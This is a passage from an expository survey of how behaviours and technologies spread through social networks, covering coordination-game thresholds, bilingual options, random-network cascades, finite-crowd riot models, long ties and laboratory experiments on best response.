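The line is the simplest case of a result by Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2007), in *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks*. They study infinite networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and find that an old technology sometimes survives only if the cost of using both lies in a narrow, intermediate range. They also describe what stops A on any such network, in a condition that *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* restates. The obstacle consists of a core of people who use B and a buffer of people who may use both:

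- Each member of the buffer has enough neighbours in the core to make B worth its cost, so *b* times their number is more than *c*.
- Each member of the core has so many neighbours in the core and buffer that B alone is the best response, even if all their other neighbours use only A.

A cannot spread from any finite group if and only if, whichever finite group you remove, the people left contain such an obstacle. The buffer may be empty, in which case the core is a cluster of the kind that stops A in the game without the third option. On the line with *c* = 0.75, one person is the buffer and everyone beyond them is the core.

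If the cost *c* of using both behaviours is below *a* − *b*, A spreads on every connected network, even from one person. Anyone with at least one neighbour who can use A gains at least *a* − *b* by adding it, which is more than *c*, so the use of both spreads to everyone. People then drop B once no neighbour depends on it. *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* proves that trees are the least favourable networks for A among those where everyone has the same number of neighbours. On a tree where everyone has *M* neighbours, A spreads only if either *c* is at most *a* − *b*, or *c* is at least (*M* − 1)*b* and A would have spread without the option of using both.

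Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, at some higher costs of using both behaviours, a better A cannot spread on any network where each person has a given number of neighbours. Lecture slides on the Immorlica paper by Nambiar, Han and Ding outline the proof. It uses a total, called a potential, that adds *b* for every link between someone who uses only A and someone who uses only B, and *c* for every person who uses both. At the payoffs chosen for the proof, each switch lowers this total or leaves it unchanged, and only finitely many switches can occur.

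A more direct argument also works at those payoffs. Suppose nobody has more than *M* neighbours and

*M*(*a* − *b*) < *c* < *b*.

Nobody gives up B while they have a neighbour who uses only B, because *c* is below *b*. Neighbours who use both are never enough to make someone add A, because *c* is above *M*(*a* − *b*). A user of B therefore adds A only if some neighbour uses only A. That neighbour must be an initial adopter, since anyone else who uses only A had no neighbours using only B when they switched. So only the initial adopters' neighbours take up both. People one step further out may switch to A if all their neighbours use both, but A spreads no further.

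If everyone has at most ten neighbours and A is 5 per cent better than B, with *a* = 1.05 and *b* = 1, any cost of using both behaviours between 0.5 and 1 stops A on every infinite network. These costs are 5 to 10 per cent of what a person with ten neighbours earns when everyone uses B. No such cost exists if A's advantage is 1/*M* or more, so this argument applies only to small improvements.

### Why one number no longer ranks networks

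When people must choose one of two behaviours, the contagion threshold ranks all networks by how easily a new behaviour can spread through them. *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2010) shows that this ranking no longer holds when people can use both.

They compare a tree with a ladder, which is two parallel lines of people with a link across at every rung. Everyone has three neighbours in both networks, apart from one person at the root of the tree, and both networks have a contagion threshold of 1/3. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, *q* is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so A spreads on neither network if people must choose one behaviour. If they can use both at a cost of 1.25, then on either network a person with one neighbour using A and two using B takes up both, which earns 2.25, against 2 from B and 1.5 from A. On the tree, the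 people beyond them each have one neighbour using both and two using B. They earn 3 from B and would earn 2.25 from both, so the spread stops.

On the ladder, the person on the other side of the same rung has one neighbour using A, one using both and one using B. A alone now earns 3 and both earns 2.75, so this person switches to A. The first person then has two neighbours using A and one using B, and drops B for the same reason. The whole rung now uses A, which puts the next rung in the position this one was in, so A spreads. The option of using both therefore helps A on the ladder, whereas at a cost of 0.75 it stopped A on the line.

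Oyama and Takahashi prove that anything that can spread on the tree can also spread on the ladder. Their method is to fold the tree onto the ladder, assigning each person in the tree a place on the ladder so that, with finitely many exceptions, their neighbours occupy the neighbouring places. People assigned to the same place can then behave as one person, and any spread on the tree has a copy on the ladder. The same method folds the four-neighbour grid onto the line. If we treat everyone on a diagonal as one person, half of each person's links go to the next diagonal and half to the previous one. Whatever spreads on the grid therefore spreads on the line, provided the cost per neighbour is the same.

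Other pairs of networks have no order at all. To show this, Oyama and Takahashi let mismatches pay, as in the 4-and-3 game. In one of their examples, two users of A earn 11 each and two users of B earn 10 each. If they differ, the user of A earns 0 and the user of B earns 3. Without the third option the threshold is 10/18, or about 0.56, so B is risk-dominant and A cannot spread on any infinite network. With it, the outcome depends on the cost per neighbour of using both:

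| Cost per neighbour | Can A take over from a finite group? | Can B? |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.67 | on some networks | on none |
| 1.67 to 2.11 | on some networks | on some others |
| above 2.11 | on none | on some networks |

A behaviour that is better for everyone but risk-dominated can still take over if the cost of combining it with the old one is low enough. On the ordinary line, the cost per neighbour must be below 0.5. At 0.4 per neighbour, or 0.8 in total, the person next to the adopters earns 20.2 by using both behaviours, 13 by using only B and 11 by using only A. The next person earns 20.2 by using both and 20 by using only B, so the new behaviour keeps spreading.

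If people on a line also interact with others two places away, and the links have suitable weights, A can take over at any cost up to 1.67. Above that, B has the advantage on any line where everyone has the same pattern of links. Oyama and Takahashi need a different network for A to take over at costs up to 2.11. It consists of a chain of people and a second row, whose members each link to two consecutive people in the chain but not to one another. When someone in the chain takes up both behaviours, the second-row member who interacts mostly with them switches straight to A. The person in the chain then has another neighbour using only A, and drops B. In the middle range of costs, B can take over on a suitable line and A on the two-row network, so neither network is always better at spreading behaviour.

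Oyama and Takahashi also prove that when mismatches give a payoff of zero, a better A can spread on some network at any cost per neighbour. This is consistent with the result of Immorlica and colleagues, who fix the number of neighbours, because Oyama and Takahashi let it vary. On the line, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, a total cost of 0.75 (0.375 per neighbour) stops A. If people also interact with those two places away, with equal weights, the same cost per neighbour gives a total of 1.5, and A spreads. The two people nearest the adopters take up both behaviours. The nearer one then drops B, because only one of their neighbours still uses B alone, and matching that neighbour gives 1, which is less than the cost of 1.5.

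*Diffusion of innovations in finite networks* (Choi and Yu, 2019) calculates how far A spreads from a single adopter on finite networks, including irregular ones. When using both behaviours reduced people's payoffs only slightly, A could spread at higher values of *q* on regular grids than on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The random networks gave almost the same results as trees. When the reduction was near the level at which using both stops being worthwhile, A spread slightly less easily on the random networks than if people had to choose one behaviour.

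### What a firm would want

A firm can influence *c*, for instance by letting its product read a rival's files or by making the two products awkward to run side by side. The best policy depends on the network. The table uses *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1 and omits ties.

| Network | Costs at which A spreads |
|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | below 0.5 or above 1 |
| Line, four neighbours | any |
| Ladder | below 0.5, or from 1 to 1.5 |
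| Tree, three neighbours | below 0.5 |

The maker of A can win on all four networks by bringing the cost of using both products below 0.5, and the guarantee for costs below *a* − *b* extends this to every connected network. Making the products hard to combine is risky for A's maker, because it works on the line, works on the ladder only if the cost does not rise too far, and fails on the tree. The maker of B wants a cost between 0.5 and 1, which stops A on three of the four networks. If it tries to keep A out by making the products completely incompatible, customers at the boundary may have to choose one, and they may choose A.

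The firms could also let users of A and users of B deal with each other directly, though less well than if they matched. Suppose a mismatched link pays 0.5 to each person on the line with *c* = 0.75, where A was stuck. The person next to the adopters now earns 2 from A alone, 1.75 from both and 1.5 from B, so they switch to A, and A spreads. Partial compatibility removes the buffer because people who drop B still earn something from neighbours who use it. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, with two technologies, this kind of compatibility never saves an inferior incumbent that would otherwise have lost. With three technologies it can, because two established firms can hold off a newcomer by making their products partly compatible with each other, which they call a "strategic alliance".

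These results assume that *c* is the same for everyone and that the quality of both products is fixed. If *c* is lower for some people than for others, the buffer may have gaps, and in an irregular network A may spread through one of them. A firm would therefore need to know how *c* varies among the people at the boundary and how those people are linked.

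## Calculations and simulations on random networks

Morris's conditions are impractical to check on an irregular network, and researchers seldom know every link in a real one. To build a random network, we specify only how many neighbours people have and link them at random. We can then calculate whether a new behaviour is likely to spread, and simulate the process to check the calculation.

### When one adopter is enough

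Most novelties fail to spread, while a few that looked no different at the start reach a whole population. Watts (2002) shows in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* that the threshold rule can produce both outcomes. In his model, one person starts with A and keeps it, and everyone else starts with B. People revise one at a time in random order, and nobody who adopts A switches back to B.

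A large random network in which people have few neighbours contains few short loops, so people near the starter see at most one adopter at first. One adopter among *k* neighbours is a share 1/*k*, which is enough to make someone switch only if *k* is at most 1/*q*. Watts calls people who meet this condition vulnerable. At *q* = 0.2, where A is four times as good as B, they are the people with up to five neighbours. A single adopter can start a large cascade only if the network has a connected group of vulnerable people whose share of the population does not shrink to zero as the population grows.

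Suppose each pair of people is linked with the same small probability. The number of neighbours then follows a Poisson distribution, with some mean *z*. If we follow a link to a person, the number *j* of that person's other neighbours is also Poisson with mean *z*. At *q* = 0.2 this person switches if *j* is at most 4, and then exposes *j* more people to A. The average number of people newly exposed is the sum of *j* times the probability of *j*, for *j* up to 4. This equals *z* times the probability that a Poisson number with mean *z* is at most 3. The spread sustains itself if

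*z* × Pr(Poisson(*z*) ≤ 3) > 1,

which holds for *z* between about 1.02 and 5.76. For other random networks, let *p_k* be the share of people with *k* neighbours. Watts's general condition is that the sum of *k*(*k* − 1)*p_k* over all *k* up to 1/*q* must exceed the average number of neighbours.

At *z* = 4, 63 per cent of the people we reach by following a link are vulnerable, and these vulnerable people have 2.8 other neighbours on average. Each exposure therefore leads to about 1.7 more. At *z* = 8, only 10 per cent are vulnerable and each exposure leads to 0.34 more, so the spread soon dies out.

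Cascades fail at low and high *z* for different reasons. When *z* is below 1, the network consists of small separate pieces. Just above 1 there is a large connected piece, but its links are so sparse that A spreads almost along a line, and the first well-connected person it reaches can stop it. When *z* is high, the network is thoroughly connected, but most people have too many neighbours for one adopter to persuade them. A disease that passes on at every contact would have only the lower limit.

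Cascades also look different at the two ends. Near the lower end, they come in all sizes, and highly connected starters are far more likely than average ones to set off a large one. Near the upper end, nearly all cascades are tiny and a few reach almost everybody, and the starter's number of neighbours matters much less. In the Poisson calculation with *q* = 0.2, the chance that a random starter sets off a large cascade is about 87 per cent at *z* = 4, 38 per cent at *z* = 5.5 and 11 per cent at *z* = 5.7, and it is zero just beyond 5.76. Someone who saw a dozen starters fail to set off a large cascade at *z* = 5.7 might well conclude, wrongly, that the network was safe.

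Watts simulated the process 1,000 times for each combination of threshold and average number of neighbours, on networks of 10,000 people. Large cascades occurred in nearly the same region as calculated. The match was not exact because the calculation assumes an infinite network.

Watts also found that a population with more varied thresholds is more vulnerable to large cascades. At *z* = 8, a large cascade is impossible if everyone's threshold is 0.2. If half the people instead have a threshold of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the average is unchanged but a large cascade becomes possible. People with the lower threshold switch after one neighbour does, provided they have at most ten neighbours, and each exposure leads to 2.4 more. More variation in the number of neighbours makes large cascades less likely.

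### The coordination game on random networks

Watts conjectured that the condition on vulnerable people determines whether a single adopter can convert a fixed share of the population. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* proves this for Morris's coordination game on random networks with almost any distribution of the number of neighbours. It defines the contagion threshold of such a network as the value of *q* below which a single adopter can convert a fixed share. Morris's definition is stricter because it requires everyone to switch.

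Even so, the threshold is never above 1/3, compared with 1/2 for networks in general. If *q* is above 1/3, only people with one or two neighbours are vulnerable. They can form chains, but every chain soon ends at somebody with three or more neighbours, who does not switch. When the number of neighbours is Poisson, the threshold is at most 1/4. If *q* is above 1/4, only people with up to three neighbours are vulnerable, and each exposure leads on average to at most 0.84 more, whatever *z* is. In one family of networks with a few very well-connected people, the threshold is at most 1/9.

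If everyone has *r* neighbours, the contagion threshold of a random network is 1/*r*, the lowest value possible. With eight neighbours each, A must be seven times as good as B to spread on a random network, but only 1.67 times as good on the grid with diagonals. Neighbours on the grid share neighbours, so one person's switch can be the second or third that somebody else sees. Randomness can also make cascades easier. The same paper describes an orderly network in which eight-ninths of the people have three neighbours and the rest have four. Its contagion threshold is 1/4, compared with 1/3 for a random network with the same numbers of neighbours.

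The treatment of ties makes a surprising difference. Watts lets tied people adopt A, whereas *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* has them keep B. At *q* = 0.2, a person with five neighbours, one of whom uses A, is tied. If such people keep B, the range of *z* in which one adopter can start a large cascade shrinks from 1.02–5.76 to about 1.11–3.86. A tiny improvement in A that breaks such ties can therefore have a large effect on a random network.

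If starters can also go back to B, two vulnerable neighbours may have to start together to set off the cascade, as on Morris's line. Where the cascade stops, both behaviours can survive. Near the lower end of the range, users of A and users of B each form a large connected group. At higher densities, the remaining users of B are scattered in small groups.

Beyond the upper end, a firm must win over at least a fixed, critical share of the population. For *z* = 8 and *q* = 0.2, with ties going to A and the initial adopters chosen at random, we calculate that this share is about 0.8 per cent. If 0.5 per cent of people start with A, fewer than 2 per cent end up with it, but if 1 per cent start with it, nearly everyone follows. Each adopter's small cascade stops separately at well-connected people when the initial share is below the critical one, but above it the cascades meet, so a well-connected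 person has several neighbours who have adopted A.

These calculations find only the outcome that a particular start leads to. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) counts the other equilibria of the game on random networks. When thresholds vary only a little between people, it generally finds equilibria at every share of A users from zero up to some limit, and a separate one in which everyone uses A. Most of these equilibria do not arise from cascades, but people who started in one would stay there.

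### Many neighbours and varied thresholds

In Watts's networks a single neighbour can be decisive. Pęski instead studies networks in which everyone has many neighbours and no single one matters much. The theory, described earlier, predicts the share of A users from the distribution of thresholds, and simulations show when this prediction holds.

In the simulations, 30 per cent of people use A whatever their neighbours do, and 30 per cent never use it. The other 40 per cent share a threshold of 0.55 in one version and 0.4 in the other. If everyone responded to the whole population, both versions would have two stable outcomes, one with 30 per cent using A and one with 70 per cent. Pęski's integral favours the 30 per cent outcome when the shared threshold is above one half and the 70 per cent outcome when it is below.

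Pęski compared two networks of about 60,000 people with about 120 neighbours each. In one, neighbours are random, and in the other, a "city", people live on a grid and interact with everyone in the 11-by-11 square around them. For each draw of thresholds, Pęski started everyone on A and let people switch until nobody wanted to, which gives the equilibrium with the most A users. Pęski then repeated this with everyone starting on B, which gives the equilibrium with the fewest A users.

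| Middle group's threshold | Random network | City |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | lowest equilibrium near 30%, highest near 70% | lowest near 30%, highest usually near 30% |
| 0.4 | lowest equilibrium near 30%, highest near 70% | both near 70% |

The starting point therefore decides the outcome on the random network but hardly matters in the city. A city is bound to contain some districts where the thresholds happen to favour the predicted outcome, which then spreads from there through overlapping neighbourhoods. The random network has no districts, so no group of people can reach the outcome before the rest.

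*Fuzzy Conventions* (Pęski, 2021), an earlier version of the theory, gives limits on the share of A users for networks of any shape. The share is weighted so that people with more links count for more. If the network is large, no neighbour carries much weight and people's numbers of neighbours are not too unequal, the share in any equilibrium almost certainly lies between the lowest and highest outcomes for the whole population, which are 30 and 70 per cent in this example.

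### Small crowds and luck

Chance also matters when everyone is linked to everyone else, as in Granovetter's riot, where changing one person's threshold stopped the riot from spreading to the whole crowd. The distribution of thresholds determines the outcome in an infinite crowd, but in a crowd of 100 the outcome also depends on who happens to turn up.

Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, calculates how much. One instigator acts unconditionally, and the other *N* − 1 people draw their thresholds independently. Let *F*(*x*) again be the probability that a threshold is at most *x*. Exactly *k* people end up taking part if two things happen. First, some group of *k* − 1 people joins one after another, so that the lowest threshold among them is at most 1/*N*, the next at most 2/*N*, and so on. Let *Q_k* be the probability that a particular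 group does this. Second, everybody else's threshold is above *k*/*N*. Multiplying by the number of possible groups gives

Pr(*k*) = C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) · *Q_k* · [1 − *F*(*k*/*N*)]^(*N* − *k*),

where C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 people from *N* − 1.

If thresholds are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, *Q_k* = *k*^(*k* − 2)/*N*^(*k* − 1). The formula comes from an old puzzle about drivers who each have a favourite space in a row and take the next free one if their favourite is taken. When *k* = *N*, it gives a probability of 1/*N* that everyone joins.

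| | Crowd of 100 | Crowd of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the instigator | 37% | 37% |
| At least half take part | about 8% | about 0.8% |
| Everyone takes part | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average number taking part | 12 | 125 |

When the crowd is a hundred times larger, the average riot is only ten times larger, so the average share taking part falls in proportion to 1/√*N*. If thresholds are evenly spread, one instigator therefore sets off a riot involving a large share of the crowd mainly when the crowd is small.

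Evenly spread thresholds are a borderline case. If low thresholds are more common, one instigator can mobilise a large share of even an infinite crowd. If low thresholds are less common, a large riot depends on luck, and its probability falls exponentially with the size of the crowd. Fontanari (2026) calculates the rate of this fall in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*. When *F*(*x*) = *x*², the average threshold is 2/3 and, in large crowds, each additional person multiplies the chance that everyone joins by about 0.74. For a crowd of 100, the chance is below one in 100 trillion.

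This corrects an approximation in the first paper, which treated the order of joining as irrelevant in large crowds and replaced *Q_k* by *F*(*k*/*N*)^*k*. For *k* = *N* that expression equals 1, so everyone would be certain to join. But a crowd can contain many people who would join eventually and nobody willing to be the third or the tenth to join. For *F*(*x*) = *x*², the most likely way for everyone to join is for the crowd's thresholds to be spread almost evenly by chance, leaving no gap at any stage.

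Luck can affect the outcome even in quite large crowds. Near the borderline between rioting and not rioting, there is a range of threshold distributions for which a finite crowd does not behave like an infinite crowd on either side. For distributions of the form *F*(*x*) = *x*^*α*, the width of this range is proportional to 1/√*N*, so it is about 32 times narrower for a million people than for a thousand. If many people have thresholds close to 1, the width is proportional to 1/ln *N*, so it is only halved when the crowd grows from a thousand people to a million.

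### Do long links help?

Easley and Kleinberg argued that people may hear of A through a link between separate groups without adopting it. Their argument follows Centola and Macy's *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), a reply to Granovetter's earlier claim that whatever spreads will reach more people through weak ties. Centola and Macy call the spread of news or a disease a simple contagion because one contact is enough. In a complex contagion, a person adopts only after at least two different people have, as may be true of a costly or risky behaviour.

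On a ring where everyone is linked to the two nearest people on each side and adopts A once two neighbours have, A needs three links to pass from one neighbourhood to the next. Two links convert the first new person, and one more is enough for the second, who is also a neighbour of the first. If *m* adopting neighbours are needed, the number of links is *m* + (*m* − 1) + … + 1 = *m*(*m* + 1)/2. Centola and Macy call the number of links between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. The ring's bridges are exactly three links wide, so replacing one local link with a distant one can leave a bridge too narrow for A to cross. A single distant link doesn't work as a shortcut either, because three would have to join the same two neighbourhoods. If everyone has ten neighbours and still adopts once two have, bridges are 15 links wide, 12 more than A needs.

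Centola and Macy simulated this on grids of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each and of 240,000 people with 48 each, replacing a growing share of the links with random ones. A few random links made A spread much faster when one adopting neighbour was enough, but made no difference when two or more were needed. In the second case, a moderate number could speed up the spread if the threshold was low, but cascades abruptly stopped succeeding beyond a critical share of random links. The range in which random links helped narrowed as the threshold rose, until it disappeared.

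So the objection is to narrow bridges rather than to distance itself. *Complex contagions* (2022) explains that wide bridges can also join distant places, for instance through overlapping groups of friends on social media. Centola also tested the idea in an online experiment.

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, reply that this conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody adopts with only one adopting neighbour. They keep the rule that two adopting neighbours are enough, but let a person with one adopter beside them on the ring adopt with a small probability *s* in each round. They then compare two networks of *n* people with an average of four neighbours each. The first is the ring above, on which A reaches everyone in about *n*/2 rounds. In the second, each person keeps only the links to the nearest person on each side, and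 random links replace the rest.

On the second network, A at first spreads slowly along the ring, through rare adoptions by people with only one adopting neighbour. In a population of a million, a block of 1,000 adopters has about 2,000 random links to people elsewhere. On average, about two pairs of these links lead to the same person, so somebody far away probably has two adopting neighbours and switches. A new block can then grow there. A block needs about √*n* people to start another in this way, and it takes about √*n*/*s* rounds to reach that size. Eckles and colleagues prove that the time to reach everyone is of this order, apart from slowly growing factors.

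With *s* fixed, a population 100 times larger therefore takes about 100 times as long on the first network but only about 10 times as long on the second. In large populations, behaviour spreads faster with the random links as long as *s* shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*. In simulations with 1,000 people, it spread faster with them once *s* was above 0.0074. Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on hundreds of real social networks, and found that adding random links shortened the time to spread more than adding links between people who already had a friend in common.

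Both sides find that replacing only a few local links with random ones slows the spread. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, this holds until the number replaced is well above √*n*. Adding random links to an intact ring speeds up even a contagion that strictly requires two adopting neighbours, reducing the time to spread from order *n* to order *n*^(2/3). Centola and Macy also found a range in which random links help. The two sides disagree about networks with many random links and few local ones, where the outcome depends on how often people adopt after only one neighbour has. Eckles and colleagues cite studies in which this happens regularly, and in which a further adopter raises the adoption rate less than fivefold.

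Their result has two limits when applied to the coordination game. First, their threshold is a number of neighbours, so an extra link can never hurt, whereas in the game a link to a user of B raises the number of A users a person needs. Second, people in their model never return to B. In the game, if people have four neighbours and *q* is between 1/4 and 1/2, someone who adopts A because of one neighbour earns less than with B, and will return to B unless a second neighbour adopts soon. Montanari and Saberi proved that when people can return and mistakes are very rare, distant links can make the wait for A exponentially longer. The case for long links is therefore strongest for behaviours that people seldom abandon once they have tried them, such as completing a training course.

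### Comparing many small networks

Xia and colleagues studied how a network's shape affects the number of equilibria. Besides the share of triangles, described earlier, they varied how unequal people's numbers of neighbours were, using 50 networks of 30 people for each setting. More unequal networks had fewer equilibria. In a very unequal network, most people are linked mainly to a few hubs and copy them, so the hubs' choices alone determine the equilibrium.

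They found that average path length, which reflects how many links separate people, accounted for both sets of results. As path length rises, the number of equilibria first grows and then shrinks. A star, where everyone copies the centre, and a plain line, where paths are longest, normally have only two equilibria each. The row of hubs described earlier falls between these extremes and has 1,024. People also took longer to settle, on average, when paths were longer.

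It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger networks, because counting equilibria soon becomes impractical as networks grow. A measure that sorts small networks generated by two methods may not sort large networks with communities. Two networks with the same average path length can also differ in the dense clusters that stop a cascade.

### The limits of simulation

Unlike a proof, a simulation covers only the networks and starting points that the researcher tries, so it cannot rule out an outcome that did not occur in its runs. If 1,000 runs contain no large cascade, the true chance could still be about 0.3 per cent, since an event with that chance fails to occur in 1,000 runs about one time in twenty. This is a serious problem near Watts's upper limit, where the cascades that a simulation is most likely to miss would reach almost everyone.

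Ignoring differences between people can affect a model's results as much as simplifying its network. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) studies a related model in which people hold private opinions and respond to their neighbours' public actions. In its numerical examples, giving everyone the average thresholds changed which actions spread, and on a grid it removed groups that would otherwise have kept their action whatever outsiders did.

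A simulation cannot be used to test the rule it runs on. Centola and Macy's program and that of Eckles and colleagues both correctly compute what follows from their assumptions, so running more simulations will not settle which assumptions are right. That requires measuring how likely a real person is to adopt a behaviour after one neighbour has, and whether that person then returns to the old one.

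## Laboratory experiments: do people follow the threshold rule?

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the payoffs and the network, so they know everyone's threshold in advance. They can then test whether people switch once enough of their neighbours have switched to reach that threshold.

### Rings and grids

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, paid 432 students to play a game in which everyone did best if all chose A, but B was safer. Two people who both chose A earned 90 points each, and two who both chose B earned 80. If they chose differently, the one who chose A earned 10 and the one who chose B earned 60. Morris's formula gives *q* = 70/(70 + 30) = 0.7, so B is risk-dominant. A person with two neighbours should choose A only if both do, and a person with four only if at least three do.

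Each group played 20 rounds with the same neighbours. After every round, people learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each behaviour, but they did not know the shape or size of the network. In most versions, people earned the average payoff over their links, which gives the same best responses as the total in the coordination game. In one version of the ring, they earned only the payoff from their worst link. The threshold stays the same in that version, but a person whose two neighbours chose different behaviours loses 50 points by choosing A, instead of 20.

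Eight groups played each version. The last two columns count the groups in which everyone agreed at some point. A group could agree on one behaviour and later on the other.

| Network | Neighbours each | Chose A in round 1 | Chose A over all rounds | Groups reaching all A | Groups reaching all B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, all linked | 2 | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| Ring of 8 | 2 | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
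| Ring of 8, paid for the worst link | 2 | 53% | 25% | 1 | 8 |
| Ring of 16 | 4 | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| Grid of 16 | 4 | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |

The ring of eight is a small test of Morris's prediction that the risk-dominant behaviour spreads along a line. One neighbour using B is enough to make B the best response, and these rings began with 2.5 users of B on average. Yet four of the eight groups settled on A within a few rounds and stayed there until the end. People who had just used A and saw one neighbour on each behaviour switched to B only 20 per cent of the time, so a few users of B often failed to start a cascade. When people earned only what their worst link paid, they switched 35 per cent of the time in the same situation, and every group reached all B at least once.

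For people with four neighbours, the choices can be set against the loss from choosing wrongly:

| Neighbours using A | Best response | Points lost by a mistake | Chose A on the ring | Chose A on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 70 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | B | 45 | 12% | 20% |
| 2 | B | 20 | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | A | 5 | 91% | 79% |
| 4 | A | 30 | 98% | 95% |

People responded sharply to the number of neighbours using A, but they switched to A when too few neighbours used it. When two neighbours used A and two used B, more than four in ten people chose A, which lost them 20 points. When three neighbours used A, far fewer made the opposite mistake of choosing B, although it lost them only 5. The size of the loss therefore cannot explain the difference. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that people were optimistic about A, or accepted a loss early in the hope of bringing their neighbours round.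 The second explanation implies that the mistake should become rarer as the end approaches, and it did. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share choosing A at an even split fell from 52 to 40 per cent on the ring and from 45 to 36 per cent on the grid.

People also had a strong tendency to repeat their last choice. On the ring of 16, when neighbours split evenly, 76 per cent of those who had just used B used it again, but only 33 per cent of those who had just used A changed to B. Some of this may be habit, and some may reflect lasting differences between people.

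A grid should allow both behaviours to survive at this threshold. On the 16-person grid, whose edges wrap round, two adjacent rows on A and two on B form an equilibrium, because everyone has three of their four neighbours in their own block. No group reached such an equilibrium. Most groups in which each person had four neighbours were still changing when the 20 rounds ended, so they may have run out of time.

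People on the grid chose B much more often than people on the ring of 16, although the instructions were identical. On the ring, some of a person's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, which is not the case on the grid. Berninghaus and colleagues found that choices changed more often on the grid, and that people who had seen their neighbours change more often were more likely to choose the safer B.

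### Close-knit and random networks

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, compared rings, random networks and small-world networks, which combine tight local links with a few long ones. People tended to settle on the better but riskier behaviour on all three, and chose it significantly more often on the small-world networks. The experiment consisted of ten runs of 18 people each. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, consider the differences between the networks small and doubt that they are statistically significant.

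Antonioni and colleagues then ran a test designed so that the structure of the network would affect the outcome. Two people who both used A earned 5 each, and two who both used B earned 3 each. If they differed, the user of A earned 1 and the user of B earned 4, so *q* is 2/3, the same as in Cassar's game. Everyone had five neighbours, so A was the best response if at least four of them used it. In one network the links were random. In the other, people belonged to four groups of five, and each person was linked to the other four members and one outsider. Each group is a cluster of density 4/5, so either behaviour can persist in it whatever the other groups do. Eighty people took part in four sessions of 20, and each session played 30 rounds on each of four networks.

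In simulations where everyone followed the threshold exactly, starting with 85 per cent on A as the participants did, the share using A ended about 31 percentage points lower on the random network than on the close-knit one. In the laboratory, nearly everyone used A on both networks, with no significant difference between them. Still, two of the eight close-knit networks ended with at least one group mostly on A and another mostly on B, so clusters can sustain different choices in practice.

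The exact rule implies that the probability of choosing A jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Antonioni and colleagues estimate a jump of less than 0.1. The probability rose gradually as more neighbours used A, and it was more than 0.5 higher for people who had just used A. When the researchers reran their simulations with these estimated probabilities, the exact rule's large predicted difference between the networks disappeared. However, the groups began with a big majority for A, and relatively few people saw the mixed neighbourhoods where the exact and estimated rules differ most.

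*Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports similar results for networks of six people. The network did not affect whether inexperienced groups settled on the better behaviour, and experienced groups settled on it whatever the network. How people reacted when somebody deviated from an established agreement also casts doubt on the theory that mistakes favour the risk-dominant behaviour.

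The network may matter more when people disagree about which outcome is better. *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2019) tested 240 people with opposed preferences and found that computer models predicted their behaviour better when the network was less random.

### How often people choose the best response

*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) is the most direct test of best response. It analyses choices from two experiments, which *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) describes in full. The 260 participants played in groups of 20. Each had four neighbours and chose red or blue in 150 rounds, with everyone choosing at once. Participants earned 1 unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half of them also earned a bonus *P* whenever they chose red, and the other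 half whenever they chose blue.

Suppose *m* of your neighbours use the colour that gives you the bonus. That colour earns you *m* + *P*, and the other earns 4 − *m*, so you should choose your own colour when

2*m* > 4 − *P*.

You need two neighbours on your colour when *P* = 1 but only one when *P* = 3, and ties cannot occur. Arditti and colleagues derive personal thresholds of this kind from an outside influence.

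The participants saw only their neighbours' last choices and did not know the network, other people's payoffs or how many rounds were left. Mäs and Helbing withheld this information so that people could still work out the best response but could not easily use a different rule, such as copying whoever earned most.

Ninety-six per cent of choices were best responses. Mistakes were rarer when they lost the player more payoff, as the logit rule assumes. The fitted curve has *β* = 1.5, so the chance of a mistake is about 18 per cent when it loses 1 unit, 1 per cent when it loses 3, and 1 in 1,800 when it loses 5. If people made mistakes at these rates on a large four-neighbour grid with no bonuses, *βa* would be 1.5, well above the Ising model's transition at 0.88, and one behaviour would keep a majority.

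The figure of 96 per cent is weaker evidence for the threshold rule than it looks. Once a group has settled, most people either see neighbours who all agree or are content with their own colour, so best response, following the majority and repeating one's last choice all give the same answer. The error rate of about 18 per cent when little is at stake is more informative about the rule, because those choices are close to the threshold.

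Mäs and Nax also found that mistakes varied with the payoffs people had recently received, in a pattern that resembles trial and error. Some people made more mistakes than others, but they found little sign that mistakes clustered in time or in one part of the network.

### What a few mistakes do to a group

In the first experiment, preferences for red and blue alternated around the ring, and everyone was linked to the two nearest people on each side. Each person therefore had two neighbours who shared their preference. If everyone starts with their own colour, nobody has a reason to change, whether *P* is 1 or 3.

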